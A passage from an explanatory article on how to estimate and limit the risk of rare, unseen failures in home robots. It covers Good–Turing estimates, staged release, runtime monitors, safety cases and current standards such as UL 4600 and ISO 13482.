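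In a second study, with 390 trials on two-armed robots, a Google model called Gemini Robotics On-Device did better than two other policies. It still worked when the instruction was in a different language, while the others failed almost completely.

The taxonomy is a good checklist, but these tests change one thing at a time, so they can't find failures that occur only when two things change together. They also run only five trials per condition, and a policy that succeeds in all five could still have a true success rate of 48%. Neither study tested hidden properties such as mass, friction, fragility and temperature, which the taxonomy includes and which often determine whether something breaks or burns.

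### Estimating what remains unseen

The failures a tester has already seen can help to estimate the chance of a new kind. Suppose a tester runs 500 trials and sorts the failures into types, such as "knocked over a glass" and "shut a cloth in the drawer". Six types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a new type is

f₁ / n = 6 / 500 = 1.2%

Here f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of trials. To see why this works, let p_i be the chance that a trial shows failure type i. The expected value of the estimate is

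E[f₁ / n] = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that type i is absent from the first n − 1 trials and appears in the nth. The sum is therefore exactly the chance that the nth trial shows a new type. The estimate is very slightly too high on average because the tester calculates it after n trials rather than n − 1.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using this number to decide when to release software. The number is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, it was at or above the true value in 53% of runs. A cautious tester therefore also needs a confidence bound.

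The estimate assumes that the trials are independent, the policy does not change between them, and the tester notices every failure and sorts it consistently. The trials must also resemble real use, which is the hardest condition to meet. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the same estimate to programs that test software with millions of random inputs, and stressed that it holds only for inputs the testing program can generate. Similarly, 500 trials in a developer's three test kitchens give an estimate only for those kitchens. If customers have gas stoves and the test kitchens do not, the 1.2% excludes every failure that involves a flame.

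The estimate also depends on how narrowly types are defined. If dropping a wine glass and dropping a steel cup count as separate types, rather than both as "dropped an object", more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a related effect in data from wearable sensors. Dividing 14 human activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 categories, and a larger share of the data then fell into categories with few examples.

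Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on the chance of a new failure type. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. When an automatic judge labelled most sessions and only some received a reliable check, they needed 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. That is worthwhile if sessions are easy to collect, but a robot at three minutes per trial would need 447 hours of trials instead of 152.

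None of these estimates measures severity, so the 1.2% could be spilled rice or burns. Li and colleagues point out that sampling can't put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to observe could do unlimited damage.

### When fixing each failure is not enough

Developers often test a system, fix whatever fails and test again. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman (2018) argues that this cycle may never make a driverless car safe enough if the real world contains very many different rare surprises.

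Suppose a robot fails in 1% of tasks. If ten equally likely faults cause these failures, each occurs in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and fixing all ten eliminates the failures. If a million equally likely faults cause them, each occurs in 1 in 100 million tasks, and fixing the first 100 to appear prevents only one in 10,000 failures. The Good–Turing estimate helps to distinguish these cases because almost every failure in the second case comes from a new fault, so the estimate stays near 1%.

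The argument depends on the assumption that each fix removes only one fault. Training a policy on one dropped glass may also help it handle other glasses, so robots could improve faster than the argument implies. But the tester has to show this by running new trials and checking whether the rate of new failure types falls.

### Limiting the job or testing every home

A maker can make the ODD countable again by selling the robot only for stated tasks in stated places, such as putting away dry dishes in a kitchen with no child in the room. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a version of the ODD for ships that also includes what human operators and fallback systems can do. A home robot's limits could likewise depend on whether a remote operator is available.

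A written limit on a robot's use does not stop people from asking it to do other things. A VLA may attempt almost any request, so a separate program has to refuse those outside the limit, and the robot has to detect when a child walks in halfway through a task. Strict limits also remove much of the reason to buy a general-purpose robot. A sensible compromise is to base the limits on possible harm. The robot could fold towels in any room but not handle knives, boiling water or medicine until it had passed much larger tests of those tasks.

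Another possibility is to test the robot in each customer's home, because policies are sensitive to local conditions such as lighting, as *AutoEval* notes. Fifty trials could show, for example, that the robot often misses a customer's dish rack. They would take about two and a half hours per home, or 25,000 hours for 10,000 homes, though a simulated copy of each kitchen could reduce the work. Site tests are a good way to check ordinary success, but they do little to rule out rare injuries, because 50 harmless trials are compatible with harm in up to 6% of tasks. The results also become less relevant when the customer moves the furniture or has visitors.

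### Releasing the robot in stages

Staged release produces far more data. If 100 robots each do 100 tasks a day, they complete 30,000 tasks in three days. If none of those tasks causes harm, the rule of three would put the harm rate below 1 in 10,000, provided that the tasks were independent and someone would have noticed any harm. The maker could then expand to 1,000 homes.

However, tasks in the same home are not independent. If one home in 100 contains something the robot handles dangerously, such as a low glass table, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 homes contains such an object. The first customers may also be unusually tidy or unusually careful around the robot.

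The robots also share one program. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that if all the traffic lights go out and 98% of 1,000 driverless taxis cope, 20 are in trouble at the same time. A faulty update could likewise cause the same accident in many homes overnight. Makers can reduce this risk by releasing each update in stages too.

Monitoring should record failures automatically. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that people file few reports, and that public archives often list a defect only once no matter how many users encounter it, which makes the Good–Turing estimate meaningless. Automatic records from homes would solve this but would reduce privacy somewhat.

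The main objection to staged release is ethical, since customers and their families bear the risk of any failures the earlier tests missed. Staged release is reasonable when the remaining failures are likely to be broken plates, but much harder to justify when they could be scalds, unless other evidence already shows that scalds are very unlikely.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A robot could instead check for itself whether conditions are familiar. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes an arrangement from safety-critical robotics in which a learned controller may act only while a monitor confirms that conditions are within a certified range. Outside that range, a simpler controller with well-understood behaviour takes over.

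Suppose 1% of tasks involve dangerous, unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor detects 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 5% of other tasks. In 1,000 tasks, it would stop the robot about 59 times. Only nine of those stops would be necessary, and it would miss one dangerous task. At 100 tasks a day, the owner would see about six stops daily and might well turn the monitor off.

Familiar-looking scenes can also be dangerous. For example, a hot pan can look the same as a cold one. Pal and colleagues add that flagging individual odd inputs does not measure how much of real use the tests have covered. A monitor that flags such inputs is therefore a safeguard that needs its own tests, including a test of whether the robot can stop safely.

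### Safety cases and current standards

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. UL 4600 covers driverless vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision.

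For a home robot, the top claim might be that it will not scald anyone in an ordinary kitchen. Supporting claims could be that the robot refuses to carry boiling water, recognises a steaming pan, and stops its arm when a person comes close. Each needs evidence, such as trials with props, tests of the stopping system and records from earlier homes. A reviewer can then see which claims have little support or depend on the same camera.

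According to UL, its *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* does not prescribe a particular technology, but the developer must argue that the system detects relevant objects within its intended operational design domain (ODD). A safety case must therefore still state where the robot may work. The first edition (2020) has extensive checklists for road vehicles but does not specifically try to provide them for other uses. UL also describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and a well-organised argument can still omit a hazard that nobody considered.

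Robot standards give little guidance on how much to test. ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those for personal use, and in June 2026 a new edition was in its approval phase. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the new edition covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. Another draft, ISO 18646-5, describes tests of how well legged service robots walk, but ISO states that the tests are not for verifying safety.

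Existing standards leave a further gap for humanoids, because most are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable without power (IEEE, 2025). ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for robots that must actively balance. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and in June 2026 it was still a committee draft. ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to humanoids in homes.
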